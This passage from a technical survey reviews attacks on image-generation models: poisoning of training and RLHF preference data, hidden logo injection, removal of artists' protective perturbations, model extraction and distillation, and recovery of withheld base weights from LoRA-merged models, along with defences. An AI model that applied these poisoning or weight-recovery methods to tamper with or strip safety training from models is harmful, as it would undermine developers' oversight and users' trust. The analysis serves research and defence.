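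That experiment measured copying rather than membership. The better-known evidence on membership comes from other kinds of model. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) poisoned less than 0.1% of the training data of classifiers and language models and made attacks on private data far more effective. With a classifier, the attacker adds copies of the target item with a wrong label. A model trained without the correctly labelled original learns the wrong label, while a model trained with it gets conflicting labels, so the two are easier to tell apart.

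A similar attack might work on a text-to-image model, with wrong captions in place of wrong labels. But the automatic captioner would correct many of them, and a denoiser can learn several captions for one picture without conflict. These experiments therefore don't show whether an outside attacker can increase membership leakage from a large diffusion model.

### Logos that appear without a trigger

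*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no secret trigger, because an advertiser wants ordinary users to see its logo. The attacker hides the logo in a set of high-quality pictures, for example as a print on a bag, leaves the captions unchanged, and publishes the set for other people to use in fine-tuning.

The attack works because models learn visual features that are missing from the captions. If a toy appears in every training picture but in none of the captions, the model can't link it to a word and treats it as part of what pictures look like. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on such a set, and the toy appeared even in a campfire scene whose prompt didn't include toys.

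The logo experiments measured how often SDXL added the logo to pictures it generated from new prompts. One training set consisted of Midjourney pictures and the other of tarot cards.

| Training pictures with the logo | Midjourney, outputs with the logo | Tarot, outputs with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the outputs did. These rates are high enough to annoy a user or please an advertiser, but they require control of a large part of the dataset, so scattering a few pictures over the web would not be enough. The realistic victim is someone who downloads the attacker's whole collection, since many people who fine-tune models download whole collections from public platforms.

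An attacker can poison a much smaller share of the data if the logo only has to appear in response to a trigger. Poisoning 5% of the data, by putting the logo only on pictures of one common object, made it appear in 48.5% of the outputs for that object. Nightshade has the same advantage, because the poisoned pictures are diluted only by the few others that share the word.

The logo can also reach models whose developers never saw the poisoned set. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from the first, it produced the logo too. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hide nearly invisible logos in pictures, and the logos become visible only when someone edits the picture with another model. In that attack, however, the attacker runs the image service or distributes the altered model.

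### Poisoned preferences

Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns to make pictures they would choose. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined 14 image models released since mid-2023. All five models with public technical reports since August 2025 use this kind of training, while none of the earlier models whose developers disclosed their methods had reported it.

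In one version, the developer first trains a reward model r, which gives a picture x a score for a prompt p. For each pair, where x_w is the preferred picture and x_l the rejected one, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred picture's score rises above the other's. The generator then produces pictures, and training adjusts its weights so that its pictures score higher.

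An attacker who can submit both pictures and preferences labels the pictures that contain the target content as better. BadReward, an attack by Duan and colleagues, also works when honest annotators choose. The attacker submits a good-looking, harmless picture alongside a visibly worse one, and alters the better picture so that the reward model's image encoder gives it the target's features. The annotators prefer that picture, and the reward model learns to reward those features. When the generator later happens to produce a picture with those features, it gets a higher score and produces more such pictures, so a small bias in the reward model grows during training.

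Direct preference optimisation, a second version of RLHF, learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It lacks this feedback loop but was about as vulnerable. The attack succeeded up to 96.88% of the time across both versions on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is the best result for any of several goals, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical attack succeeds.

Access is the weak point of the scenario, because preference datasets are small and expensive and the attacker has to get pairs into the one that a developer uses. For the version with honest annotators, the attacker also has to know which encoder the reward model is built on. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that access to the annotation workforce is a premise of their threat model and "not a verifiable fact". Some developers now have a vision-language model choose between the pictures, and these experiments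 don't show whether it would prefer the altered picture.

### Filters and purification

A developer's first chance to stop poisoned samples is before training. Comparing each caption with its picture catches crude mislabelling, and recaptioning repairs it. Neither helps much against Nightshade, because its captions are correct. Shan and colleagues also tried discarding images with an unusually high training loss, but this filter found fewer than half of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones. In a collection of 600 million pictures, that would be 60 million wrongly flagged.

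Checking pictures one by one also fails against Silent Branding. In a test, people and GPT-4o both rejected few of the poisoned pictures, and GPT-4o flagged them about as often as it wrongly flagged the originals. GPT-4o could spot the logo when given several pictures at once and asked what they had in common. Jang and colleagues show examples of this but give no detection rate, and they note that the comparison takes a lot of computation.

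Another approach is to alter every picture slightly before use to try to destroy whatever the attacker added. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations disrupt most attacks on captioners, unless the attacker prepares the pictures to survive them. A stronger method, DiffPure, adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. It stopped the attack, but the captions got worse because the process also removes real detail. Running a diffusion model over every image in a web-scale collection would also take a lot of computation.

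Later training can weaken earlier poisoning. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, a poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a well-known politician when asked for a joker, and the effect gradually faded during RLHF with clean preferences for the same word. But a developer who doesn't know which word the poison affects may not train on it.

Most work on purification instead targets the perturbations that artists add to their own pictures. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, distinguish two kinds. One kind, which includes Glaze, makes the encoder represent the picture as something unrelated, as Nightshade does. The other is chosen to make the denoiser's loss as large as possible. Both are meant to stop someone from teaching a model a new subject or style from a handful of protected pictures.

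Styborski and colleagues found that these perturbations disrupt training mostly at the less noisy steps. At noisier steps, the random noise hides the small change to the picture but leaves the outlines of the subject visible. Their defence compresses the pictures, trains only at the noisier steps and ignores the loss outside the subject. Against six kinds of protection, it produced results close to those from training on clean pictures. They tested it on Textual Inversion, so it may not work as well when a developer trains the whole model and needs the fine detail.

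LightShed, presented in 2025, tries to remove the perturbation itself. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade are public, so anyone can run them on clean pictures and collect pairs of protected and unprotected versions. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), LightShed trains an autoencoder on such pairs to extract only what the tool added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the remaining steps. LightShed measures the entropy of the extracted pattern, a measure of how much information it contains, and flags the picture as protected if the entropy is above a threshold. It then subtracts the pattern:

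$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

LightShed works because the perturbations have a more regular structure than the pictures that contain them. It reconstructs the perturbations well for several tools, even when an artist has combined two of them. A protection with less structure might be harder to recognise, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* proposes looking for one. LightShed would then need training on new pairs of clean and protected images, which anyone could make as soon as the new tool became public.

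Removing protection from a picture may not require specialised training. Noisy Upscaling adds noise to the protected picture and passes it through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* uses general image models such as FLUX.

### Sabotage and self-defence

The technique that lets an advertiser spread a logo can also help illustrators who don't want models trained on their work. Jang and colleagues suggest that their method could hide a watermark in an artist's pictures, so that the output of a model trained on them would reveal their use.

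Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as protection for people whose work web scrapers take despite opt-outs and do-not-crawl requests. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), an interview with Shawn Shan, also describes it as a way for artists to "fight back". On this view, the artist publishes an altered picture on their own page, and it harms only developers who take it without permission. The tool can be useful even if it fails to corrupt a model. Checking and purifying scraped pictures costs money and lowers their quality, as Wu and colleagues argue in the case of attacks on captioners. This makes licensed pictures more attractive.

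The argument is stronger for Glaze than for Nightshade. Glaze tries to keep a model from learning one artist's style, and if it works, the model lacks only something the artist never agreed to give. Nightshade damages what the model learned about dogs from everybody else's pictures. This harms people who use the model, and might also harm a university group that collected the picture in good faith. A developer can't tell from the picture who altered it or why, and so has to treat an artist's protest and a competitor's sabotage the same way.

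The protection may not help artists for long, because copies of a picture can stay in other people's collections for years, and its owner can't replace them when somebody publishes a better purifier. A developer who has kept a copy can wait for a purifier that works.

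## Copying a model from its outputs and recovering its weights

An attacker who only wants to sell pictures like another model's can train a substitute on that model's outputs. The original model's exact weights are more useful because they also allow white-box attacks, such as membership tests that use gradients, but they are much harder to get from a service that returns only pictures.

### Copying a GAN from 50,000 pictures

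Hu and Pang copied GANs in three steps:

1. The attacker collects generated pictures, either by sending random latent codes to the generator or by downloading samples that the owner has published.
2. The attacker trains a new GAN on these pictures as if they were real photographs.
3. During training, the attacker keeps the version whose outputs have the lowest FID against the victim's outputs.

The goal of model extraction is the copy itself, whereas LOGAN's membership attack trains the same kind of local copy only to score candidate images. Accuracy is the FID between the copy's outputs and the victim's outputs, and fidelity is the FID between the copy's outputs and the victim's training data. Both are distances, so lower values are better for the attacker, despite the names.

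The attacked models were two types of GAN, PGGAN and SNGAN, trained on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of about 200,000 faces or 126,000 churches. The attacker did not need to know which type the model was. The table shows the results with 50,000 generated pictures.

| Data | Victim | Copy | Accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's own FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| Faces | PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
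| Faces | SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| Faces | SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |
| Churches | PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.68 | 8.28 | 5.88 |
| Churches | PGGAN | SNGAN | 6.11 | 14.05 | 5.88 |
| Churches | SNGAN | PGGAN | 2.21 | 14.56 | 12.72 |
| Churches | SNGAN | SNGAN | 8.76 | 30.04 | 12.72 |

PGGAN, the stronger design, made the better copy of every victim, so an attacker gains more from a good architecture than from matching the victim's. FID compares sets of pictures, so the accuracy of 1.02 in the first row means that the copy produces much the same mix of faces as the victim. The two models generally won't turn the same latent code into the same face, so Hu and Pang go too far in calling the result "a perfect extraction attack".

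### The gap between the copy and the training data

Every copy in the table is further from the real data than its victim, because the copy learns from the victim's pictures and the victim has learned the real distribution only imperfectly. Even a perfect copy of the PGGAN face model would have a fidelity of 3.40, the victim's own FID.

Hu and Pang sorted the pictures into 30 clusters of similar faces to see where the errors arise. Clusters that were large in the training data tended to be even larger in the victim's output and larger again in the copy's, while small clusters shrank at both stages. Copying therefore worsens the victim's under-representation of unusual faces.

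Real training images help an attacker more than the same number of generated ones. The table shows the fidelity of copies of the PGGAN face model.

| Pictures used for the copy | PGGAN copy | SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 generated | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 50,000 generated and about 20,000 real | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 90,000 generated | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated and about 41,000 real | 4.15 | 7.02 |
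| 50,000 generated and about 61,000 real | 3.78 | 6.59 |

Hu and Pang conclude that fidelity stops improving as the number of queries grows. A limit must exist, since the copy can only approach the victim, but their experiment didn't reach it. Each further 20,000 pictures improved the PGGAN copy by less, 0.28 and then 0.21, but the SNGAN copy's gains were still rising at 90,000 pictures, from 0.91 to 1.00.

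The SNGAN copy trained on 90,000 faces generated by PGGAN had a slightly better FID against the real data than the SNGAN trained on the real faces, at 7.38 compared with 7.60. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits Hu and Pang's argument that a generator's output is easier to learn than photographs, because a fixed function produced it.

We can't tell from the last row how much the victim's pictures contributed. An attacker who holds 61,000 real faces could train a GAN on those alone, and the comparison doesn't include such a GAN.

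An attacker who also has the discriminator D can use it to select the most realistic of the victim's pictures. The formula for the best possible discriminator can be rearranged to show how much more common a picture is in the real data than in the generator's output:

$$\frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)}$$

Hu and Pang use this ratio in a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which goes through the generated pictures in turn and either keeps the current one or replaces it with the next. If D gives the current picture 0.5 and the next one 0.2, their ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the next picture has a 25% chance of replacing the current one. Pictures that the generator makes too often become rarer in the resulting set. On a toy dataset of points in 25 clusters, the sampler raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 94.2% to 95.6%. With images, it helped most when the victim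 was an SNGAN, the weaker generator. The attacker also needs some real images to calibrate D.

### Using the copy for other subjects

A copied bedroom generator makes only bedrooms, so Hu and Pang tested whether such a copy would help an attacker who wanted a different kind of picture. Their victim was a StyleGAN trained on more than 3 million bedroom photographs, and they trained a PGGAN copy on 50,000 of its outputs. The copy had an accuracy of 4.12 and a fidelity of 6.97. They then trained it further on photographs of other rooms.

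| New training data | Photographs | FID, trained from scratch | FID, starting from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50,000 | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| Classrooms | about 168,000 | 20.34 | 16.47 |

Starting from the copy helped the attacker in both cases, and 16.47 was the best result that any PGGAN had reached on the classrooms. But Hu and Pang compare it only with a model trained from scratch. The bedroom photographs are also public, and a PGGAN trained on 50,000 of them might have been just as good a starting point. The experiment shows that a copy is useful for subjects other than the victim's, but it doesn't show that stealing one was the easiest way to get that benefit.

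### Image-translation models

Some generators take a picture and return a changed version of it, such as a photograph redrawn as a painting. They should be easier to copy than a GAN that starts from random codes. The attacker chooses the input x and receives the victim's answer F(x), so training a substitute S is ordinary supervised learning:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\|S(x) - F(x)\|$$

The victim's developer may have had a harder task than the attacker. Many of these models are trained on a set of photographs and a separate set of paintings, in which no painting matches any of the photographs. The attacker can train on matched pairs, because the victim returns a painting for each photograph the attacker submits.

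Accuracy in Hu and Pang's sense would be a poor measure of success here, because a substitute could have a low FID even if it returned convincing paintings of the wrong scenes. Comparing S(x) with F(x) for each of a set of new photographs would reveal such errors.

### Text-to-image services

A text-to-image service also gives an attacker matched pairs of prompts and pictures. Because good open models exist, the attacker would probably fine-tune one of them on these pairs rather than train a substitute from scratch, hoping to copy the service's style, its ability to follow prompts or some speciality. This is called distillation. OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, according to *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), but such terms don't physically stop anyone.

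Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, measured how well an attacker can copy a style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on four to six works by each of 28 artists and treated the result as the closed service. The attacker collected its pictures in an artist's style and used them to fine-tune an ordinary copy of v1.5. The researchers compared the two models' outputs using CSD, an automated measure of stylistic similarity. Without any defence, the CSD score was 0.83 when the attacker used DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a subject from a few pictures, and 0.79 with Textual Inversion. The results don't include a score for the attacker's model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this similarity came from the collected pictures.

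Wang and colleagues did report the starting point, and it makes their results look rather odd. In their main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned an open model called SSD on 500 pairs. They rated the quality of its pictures with QAlign, an automated score where higher is better. The table shows the results with PixArt, another open model, as the victim.

| Subject of the prompts | SSD before copying | Copy, no defence | Copy, best of five older defences | Copy, RAPID |
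|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 4.63 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| Pokémon | 4.62 | 3.68 | 2.22 | 1.45 |
| Human faces | 4.91 | 4.18 | 3.13 | 1.91 |
| Landscapes | 4.51 | 4.32 | 3.13 | 1.74 |

Even without a defence, copying made the attacker's model worse in 15 of the 16 combinations of victim and subject. In four of the 16, the victim was also SSD, so the attacker had no new ability to gain. A copy could still have picked up the victim's style while losing quality, but QAlign doesn't measure style, and Wang and colleagues report the FID only for models after training. Their experiment is good evidence that a defence can spoil training on a service's pictures, but it provides little evidence of how much an attacker gains from an undefended service. A serious competitor would also collect far more than 500 pairs.

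### Limiting and altering what customers receive

The simplest defence is to limit how many pictures each customer can generate. With 10,000 queries, Hu and Pang's SNGAN copy of the face model scored above 10 on both accuracy and fidelity, where lower is better, compared with 4.49 and 9.29 with 50,000 queries. But a limit low enough to prevent copying would also affect many honest customers, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. A limit also does little to protect a narrow speciality, since Gao and colleagues' attacker needed only about ten pictures per artist in some tests.

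A provider can instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as large volumes or prompts that explore the model systematically. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can slow down, mix in ordinary prompts or draw prompts from public collections. Stricter detection then flags more honest customers. (Providers of language models have reported distillation through their services and already use such detectors.)

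Hu and Pang also tried changing the latent codes that customers submit. In linear interpolation, the provider picks two submitted codes and generates pictures from nine points on the line between them. This makes the pictures resemble one another. It also moves the codes away from the distribution the generator expects. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian codes, each coordinate of a point between them has the variance

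$$\text{Var}\big((1-a)z_1 + a z_2\big) = (1-a)^2 + a^2$$

which falls to ½ at the midpoint. Another version changes one visible attribute at a time, such as age or hairstyle. Customers of either version get less variety than they asked for. With an image-translation service, the provider can't do this at all, because the customer expects the answer to match the picture submitted.

Other defences alter the finished pictures instead of the codes. Hu and Pang tested random noise, blurring, JPEG compression and small changes that fool an image classifier. All made the copy worse. As the number of queries grew, only random noise and the attribute changes remained effective. Hu and Pang warn that an attacker may be able to remove the noise.

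### What protecting each picture costs

Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools compute a separate change for every picture. A two-minute wait per picture is acceptable for an artist but not for a service with millions of customers. The table shows the extra time per picture. Wang and colleagues used pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and Gao and colleagues used 512 by 512, on different hardware, so their times are not directly comparable.

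| Method | How it works | Extra seconds per picture | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | 200 optimisation steps | 120.27 | Wang and colleagues |
| Glaze | 200 optimisation steps | 120.15 | Wang and colleagues |
| PhotoGuard | 200 optimisation steps | 118.94 | Wang and colleagues |
| FGSM | one optimisation step | 4.53 | Wang and colleagues |
| RAPID | altered decoder | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
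| Mist | repeated optimisation | 20.41 | Gao and colleagues |
| CosAttack | repeated optimisation | 17.72 | Gao and colleagues |
| AdvWM | separate network, one pass | 0.030 | Gao and colleagues |
| WaveGuard | separate network, one pass | 0.025 | Gao and colleagues |

At 120 seconds each, a million pictures would occupy one GPU for almost four years. At 0.025 seconds, they would take about seven hours.

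Gao and colleagues' own method, WaveGuard, trains a network once to produce a faint pattern for any picture, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel may change. The pattern makes Stable Diffusion's encoder represent the picture more like a fixed black-and-white image. With DreamBooth, WaveGuard lowered the copy's stylistic similarity from 0.83 to 0.64. Mist lowered it to 0.46, but took about 800 times as long and changed the pictures more. A provider who can spare 20 seconds per picture would get more protection from Mist.

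RAPID needs no extra step because Wang and colleagues build the change into the service's own decoder, which they retrain before deployment. For each latent array, the original decoder produces a clean picture x_r and the new one a protected picture x_p. A public encoder E_s and decoder D_s stand in for the attacker's, and training minimises

$$L = \lambda_v L_{\text{visible}} - \lambda_z\,\|E_s(x_p) - E_s(x_r)\|^2 - \lambda_c\,\Delta E\big(D_s(E_s(x_p)),\, x_r\big)$$

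The first term penalises differences that a customer could see. The second rewards a large shift in how the attacker's encoder represents the picture. The third rewards wrong colours after the picture has passed through the attacker's encoder and decoder, using ΔE, a standard measure of colour difference.

The third term is there because a large shift in the latent array doesn't always do visible damage. When Wang and colleagues trained a decoder only to maximise the shift, the gap between the latent arrays was 115, but the average colour difference after decoding was 2.8. RAPID had a smaller gap, 104, but a larger colour difference, 7.2.

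Older methods are weaker when they have to work through a shared decoder. Glaze computes a separate change for each picture, so it can push each one towards its own target. A shared decoder uses one set of weights for every picture, and there may be no small adjustment to those weights that moves all the pictures towards their targets at once. RAPID only has to move each picture away from its own clean version, in any direction the decoder can produce. Wang and colleagues adapted five older methods to their decoder, so the earlier table doesn't measure how well Glaze or Nightshade work in their original form.

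### Training on protected pictures anyway

Both groups tested attackers who process the pictures before training or train in a more robust way. The last column of the table shows how much of the defence's effect disappeared. 0% means the defence worked as before, and 100% means the copy scored as if there had been no defence.

| Defence and measure | Attacker's response | Score | Share of the effect undone |
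|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID, QAlign (3.10 undefended, 1.59 defended) | cropping | 1.87 | 19% |
| | more robust training | 2.31 | 48% |
| | passing pictures through another autoencoder | 2.39 | 53% |
| | JPEG compression | 2.59 | 66% |
| | added noise | 2.74 | 76% |
| WaveGuard, CSD (0.859 undefended, 0.613 defended) | blurring | 0.688 | 30% |
| | JPEG compression | 0.760 | 60% |
| | DiffPure | 0.825 | 86% |

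Wang and colleagues conclude that RAPID is robust because no response brought QAlign back to 3.10. That is generous, since adding noise takes no skill and undid three quarters of the damage by that measure. FID gives different results, with noise undoing only about a third of the damage and more robust training undoing over 90%. Wang and colleagues' main tests of RAPID also omit DiffPure, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge almost cancelled the effect of WaveGuard.

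RAPID's effect also depended on the attacker's choice of model and training method. With PixArt as the victim and animal faces as the subject, it lowered QAlign from 3.10 to 1.59 when the attacker used SSD, but only from 4.31 to 3.45 with SDXL and from 3.27 to 2.74 with PixArt. When the attacker fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, QAlign fell from 3.30 to 2.58. A company trying to build a competing product would probably fine-tune all the weights.

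Diluting the protected pictures with clean ones helped the attacker less than one might expect. RAPID still kept the QAlign score at 2.54 when only a fifth of the training pictures were protected. Dilution weakened WaveGuard more. Measured by CSD, WaveGuard worked as well with half the pictures protected as with all of them, but with a fifth protected the similarity was 0.82, close to the 0.84 of an undefended copy.

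RAPID could also inconvenience honest customers. Someone who buys a picture and then edits it with a program based on latent diffusion sends it through an encoder and decoder like the attacker's, so the colours should shift too. Wang and colleagues checked that the pictures look normal when they leave the service, which doesn't cover this case.

### Why pictures alone don't reveal the weights

None of these attacks recovers the victim's weights, and more pictures wouldn't change that, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same pictures. Consider a small network with two hidden units:

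$$y = v_1\,h(w_1 x) + v_2\,h(w_2 x)$$

Exchanging w₁ with w₂ and v₁ with v₂ leaves every output unchanged. The units in a layer with 1,000 hidden units can be ordered in 1,000! ways without changing the outputs. If h is the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling w₁ and halving v₁ also has no effect on the outputs.

An attacker who has a GAN's pictures but not their latent codes can't determine which code gives which picture. Rotating a standard Gaussian doesn't change it, so a generator that first rotates its code produces the same distribution of pictures as one that doesn't. Real services add practical obstacles by rounding pixel values to whole numbers, often choosing the starting noise themselves and returning only the result of many denoising steps.

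An attacker who wants a competing product doesn't need the original weights, since any weights that produce the same pictures will do. Recovering the originals matters to someone who wants the exact model that a developer withheld.

### Solving for a shared base model

Weights can reveal other weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start from several models that their makers fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA and then merged. From a single merged model, nobody can work out the base. With several, it becomes possible, because each differs from the base by a matrix of low rank. For each layer, fine-tuned model i has the weights

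$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \text{rank}(M_i) \leq r$$

The base W is the same for all of them, and r is small. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the W and the M_i that fit these equations best:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|W'_i - (W + M_i)\|^2 \quad \text{with } \text{rank}(M_i) \leq r$$

It starts with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as its estimate of W, then alternates between two steps. The first step subtracts the current estimate from each W′_i and uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the r strongest components of the difference, which gives M_i. The second step subtracts each M_i from its W′_i and averages the results to get a better estimate of W.

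Take a layer with three rows and three columns, and suppose that three people each fine-tuned it with an adapter of rank 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each adapter adds 3 to a single entry:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&4&1\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_1 = \begin{pmatrix}5&1&0\\0&4&1\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&7&1\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_3 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&4&1\\1&0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

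The attacker sees only the last three. Their average has 3, 5 and 4 on the diagonal, so each diagonal entry is 1 too high. Subtracting this average from W′₁ leaves a matrix with 2, −1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its strongest component is the 2, so the estimate of M₁ has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The attacker estimates M₂ and M₃ the same way, subtracts each estimate from its model, and averages again. The new average has 2⅓, 4⅓ and 3⅓ on the diagonal, so the error has fallen from 1 to ⅓. Each later round divides the error by three again.

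In this example, one could also find each entry of W by taking the value on which two of the three models agree. That wouldn't work with a real adapter, which changes nearly every entry. The SVD still works because the changes have few independent directions, even when they affect every entry.

The attacker can work out the ranks by comparing the fine-tuned models. Subtracting one from another cancels the base and leaves M_i − M_j, whose rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. Horwitz and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations, and comparing all pairs gave the right ranks every time. The same comparison can identify a model with a different base. When they added a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 to a group of fine-tuned v1.5 models, its difference from the others had full rank.

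The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with five adapters from Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned models. The weight error is the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error, averaged over layers. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical pictures.

| Estimate of the base model | Error in the weights | LPIPS to the base model's pictures |
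|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | −6.9 | 0.514 |
| Average of the five | −7.5 | 0.482 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −17.8 | 0.009 |

An error of −17.8 means that a typical recovered weight is off by about one billionth. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about that far apart, so the recovery is close to exact. Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of the few layers recovered badly, but the LPIPS score shows that those layers hardly affect the pictures. With six adapters whose ranks ranged from 8 to 100, the error was −14.5 and LPIPS rose to 0.073.

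The method also worked on the language model Mistral-7B, using 12 fine-tuned versions from one stage of its training and 8 from another. It took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. The method needs no training data and never runs the model.

Both base models were already public, so Horwitz and colleagues could check the recovered weights against them. The attack matters when a developer withholds the base, for example because it lacks safety training, and publishes several merged LoRA versions. In 2024 they knew of no developer who had done this with a large model, and of no defence. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Publishing only one version would prevent this attack, and so would fine-tuning all the weights, because the differences from the base would then generally have full rank.

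The same method could also help honest users. A user who suspects a backdoor in a merged model could recover the base model from other models in the family and examine what the merged model adds to it.

### Proving that someone stole a model

Watermarks are the usual way for an owner to prove that a model was stolen. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides them by where the mark is placed. Gaussian Shading hides a message in the starting noise, so a thief who runs the model with fresh noise gets pictures without the message. Stable Signature retrains the decoder to put a fixed string of bits into every picture. Fresh noise doesn't remove that mark, but thieves can weaken marks of this type by fine-tuning or by attacks designed to remove them. A thief who has the weights of a latent diffusion model could also try replacing the marked decoder with a public one.

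A watermark would have to pass from the pictures into a substitute model trained on them. Wang and colleagues are uncertain whether watermarks survive this transfer. Visible marks sometimes do, as Jang and colleagues' logos did.

Jiang and colleagues propose using membership inference as proof instead, so that the owner doesn't have to change the model. Their test works as follows:

1. The owner keeps part of the training data secret as an evidence set.
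2. A verifier, such as an expert appointed by a court, gets the suspect model's weights. For each evidence picture, the verifier adds noise at 50 randomly chosen steps, lets the model reconstruct the picture, and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as its score.
3. As in Tang and colleagues' test of single images, quantile regression sets a threshold for each picture, here one that only a small share α of non-members should fall below. A picture below its threshold counts as a hit.
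4. The verifier checks whether the number of hits is too high for chance, with a probability below one in a million.
5. The suspect model must also differ clearly from public reference models that never trained on the evidence set.

A weak signal from each picture is enough, as in Hilprecht and colleagues' test of sets. Suppose the evidence set has 5,000 pictures and α is 1%. An unrelated model should then produce about 50 hits, and about 90 would be enough to pass step 4. A model that produces hits on only 2% of the pictures, which is 100 hits, would therefore normally pass.

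This sensitivity is also a risk. If slightly wrong thresholds made 2% of the evidence pictures count as hits on any model, an innocent developer's model would produce about 100 hits and would not be cleared at this step. The comparison with reference models guards against this, provided that those models resemble the suspect enough. The evidence set also has to be private, because a competitor who had collected the same pictures from the web would look like a thief.

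Jiang and colleagues report that the test remains reliable after a thief fine-tunes or perturbs the stolen weights, and is more robust than watermarks. They also argue, correctly, that a thief with the whole training set couldn't guess which pictures the owner had chosen. But this offers little protection, because the thief could try to weaken the model's memorization of all the training pictures at once.

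The test mainly addresses stolen weights. Jiang and colleagues exclude models retrained from scratch and treat distillation as a borderline case. A substitute built from a service's generated images was never trained on the evidence set, but it may still carry a weak trace of the victim's training data, as LOGAN's local copies did.

Proof by membership also conflicts with privacy, because it works only if the model has memorized its training data. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and δ close to 0, any test with a 1% false-positive rate would get at most about 55 hits on average among the 5,000 evidence pictures, too few to distinguish a stolen model from an unrelated one.

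## Membership tests of single images on large released models

Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on 2,500 pictures may make dozens of passes over them. Training such a model from scratch takes roughly one pass over hundreds of millions of images, so a typical image affects the weights once, at a single noise level. The number of training steps per image, the measure that best fitted the fine-tuning results, is about a thousandth for Stable Diffusion v1 and 0.4 to 60 for the fine-tuned models. Some images had more influence because CompVis trained in stages and left duplicates in the data.

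Suitable non-members are also hard to find. Researchers who fine-tune a model can randomly set aside some images beforehand, but nobody did this for Stable Diffusion. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* that its training collection of more than 2 billion images has no test set. Training shadow models instead is impractical. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that one training run costs $600,000, so 16 shadow models would cost almost $10 million.

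### CopyMark and its two objections

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, reviewed how researchers had tested these attacks and raised two objections. First, the small models were over-trained. They had made 300 to 4,096 passes over their data, which lowers the loss on members far more than one pass would. Second, the datasets were shifted, meaning that members and non-members came from different sources, so a test could succeed by recognising the source. Dubiński and colleagues had warned about both problems a year earlier and had already run attacks on a fairer dataset, although Liang and You present themselves as the first to discover that these tests overstated the attacks' performance. Liang and You's contribution is CopyMark, a benchmark that compares the attacks on several models.

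Two of CopyMark's five setups have the old faults, and the other three are free or nearly free of them. To measure the shift between members and non-members, Liang and You turned every image into a CLIP vector, reduced each vector to three numbers and looked for the plane that best separates the two groups. This method doesn't query the image generator, so it should be right only about half the time if the groups are alike.

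| Model | Members | Non-members | Passes | Accuracy of the CLIP separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model for faces | CelebA | FFHQ, another set of faces | 500 | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | COCO | 1 | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | LAION, captions translated into English | 1 | 52% |
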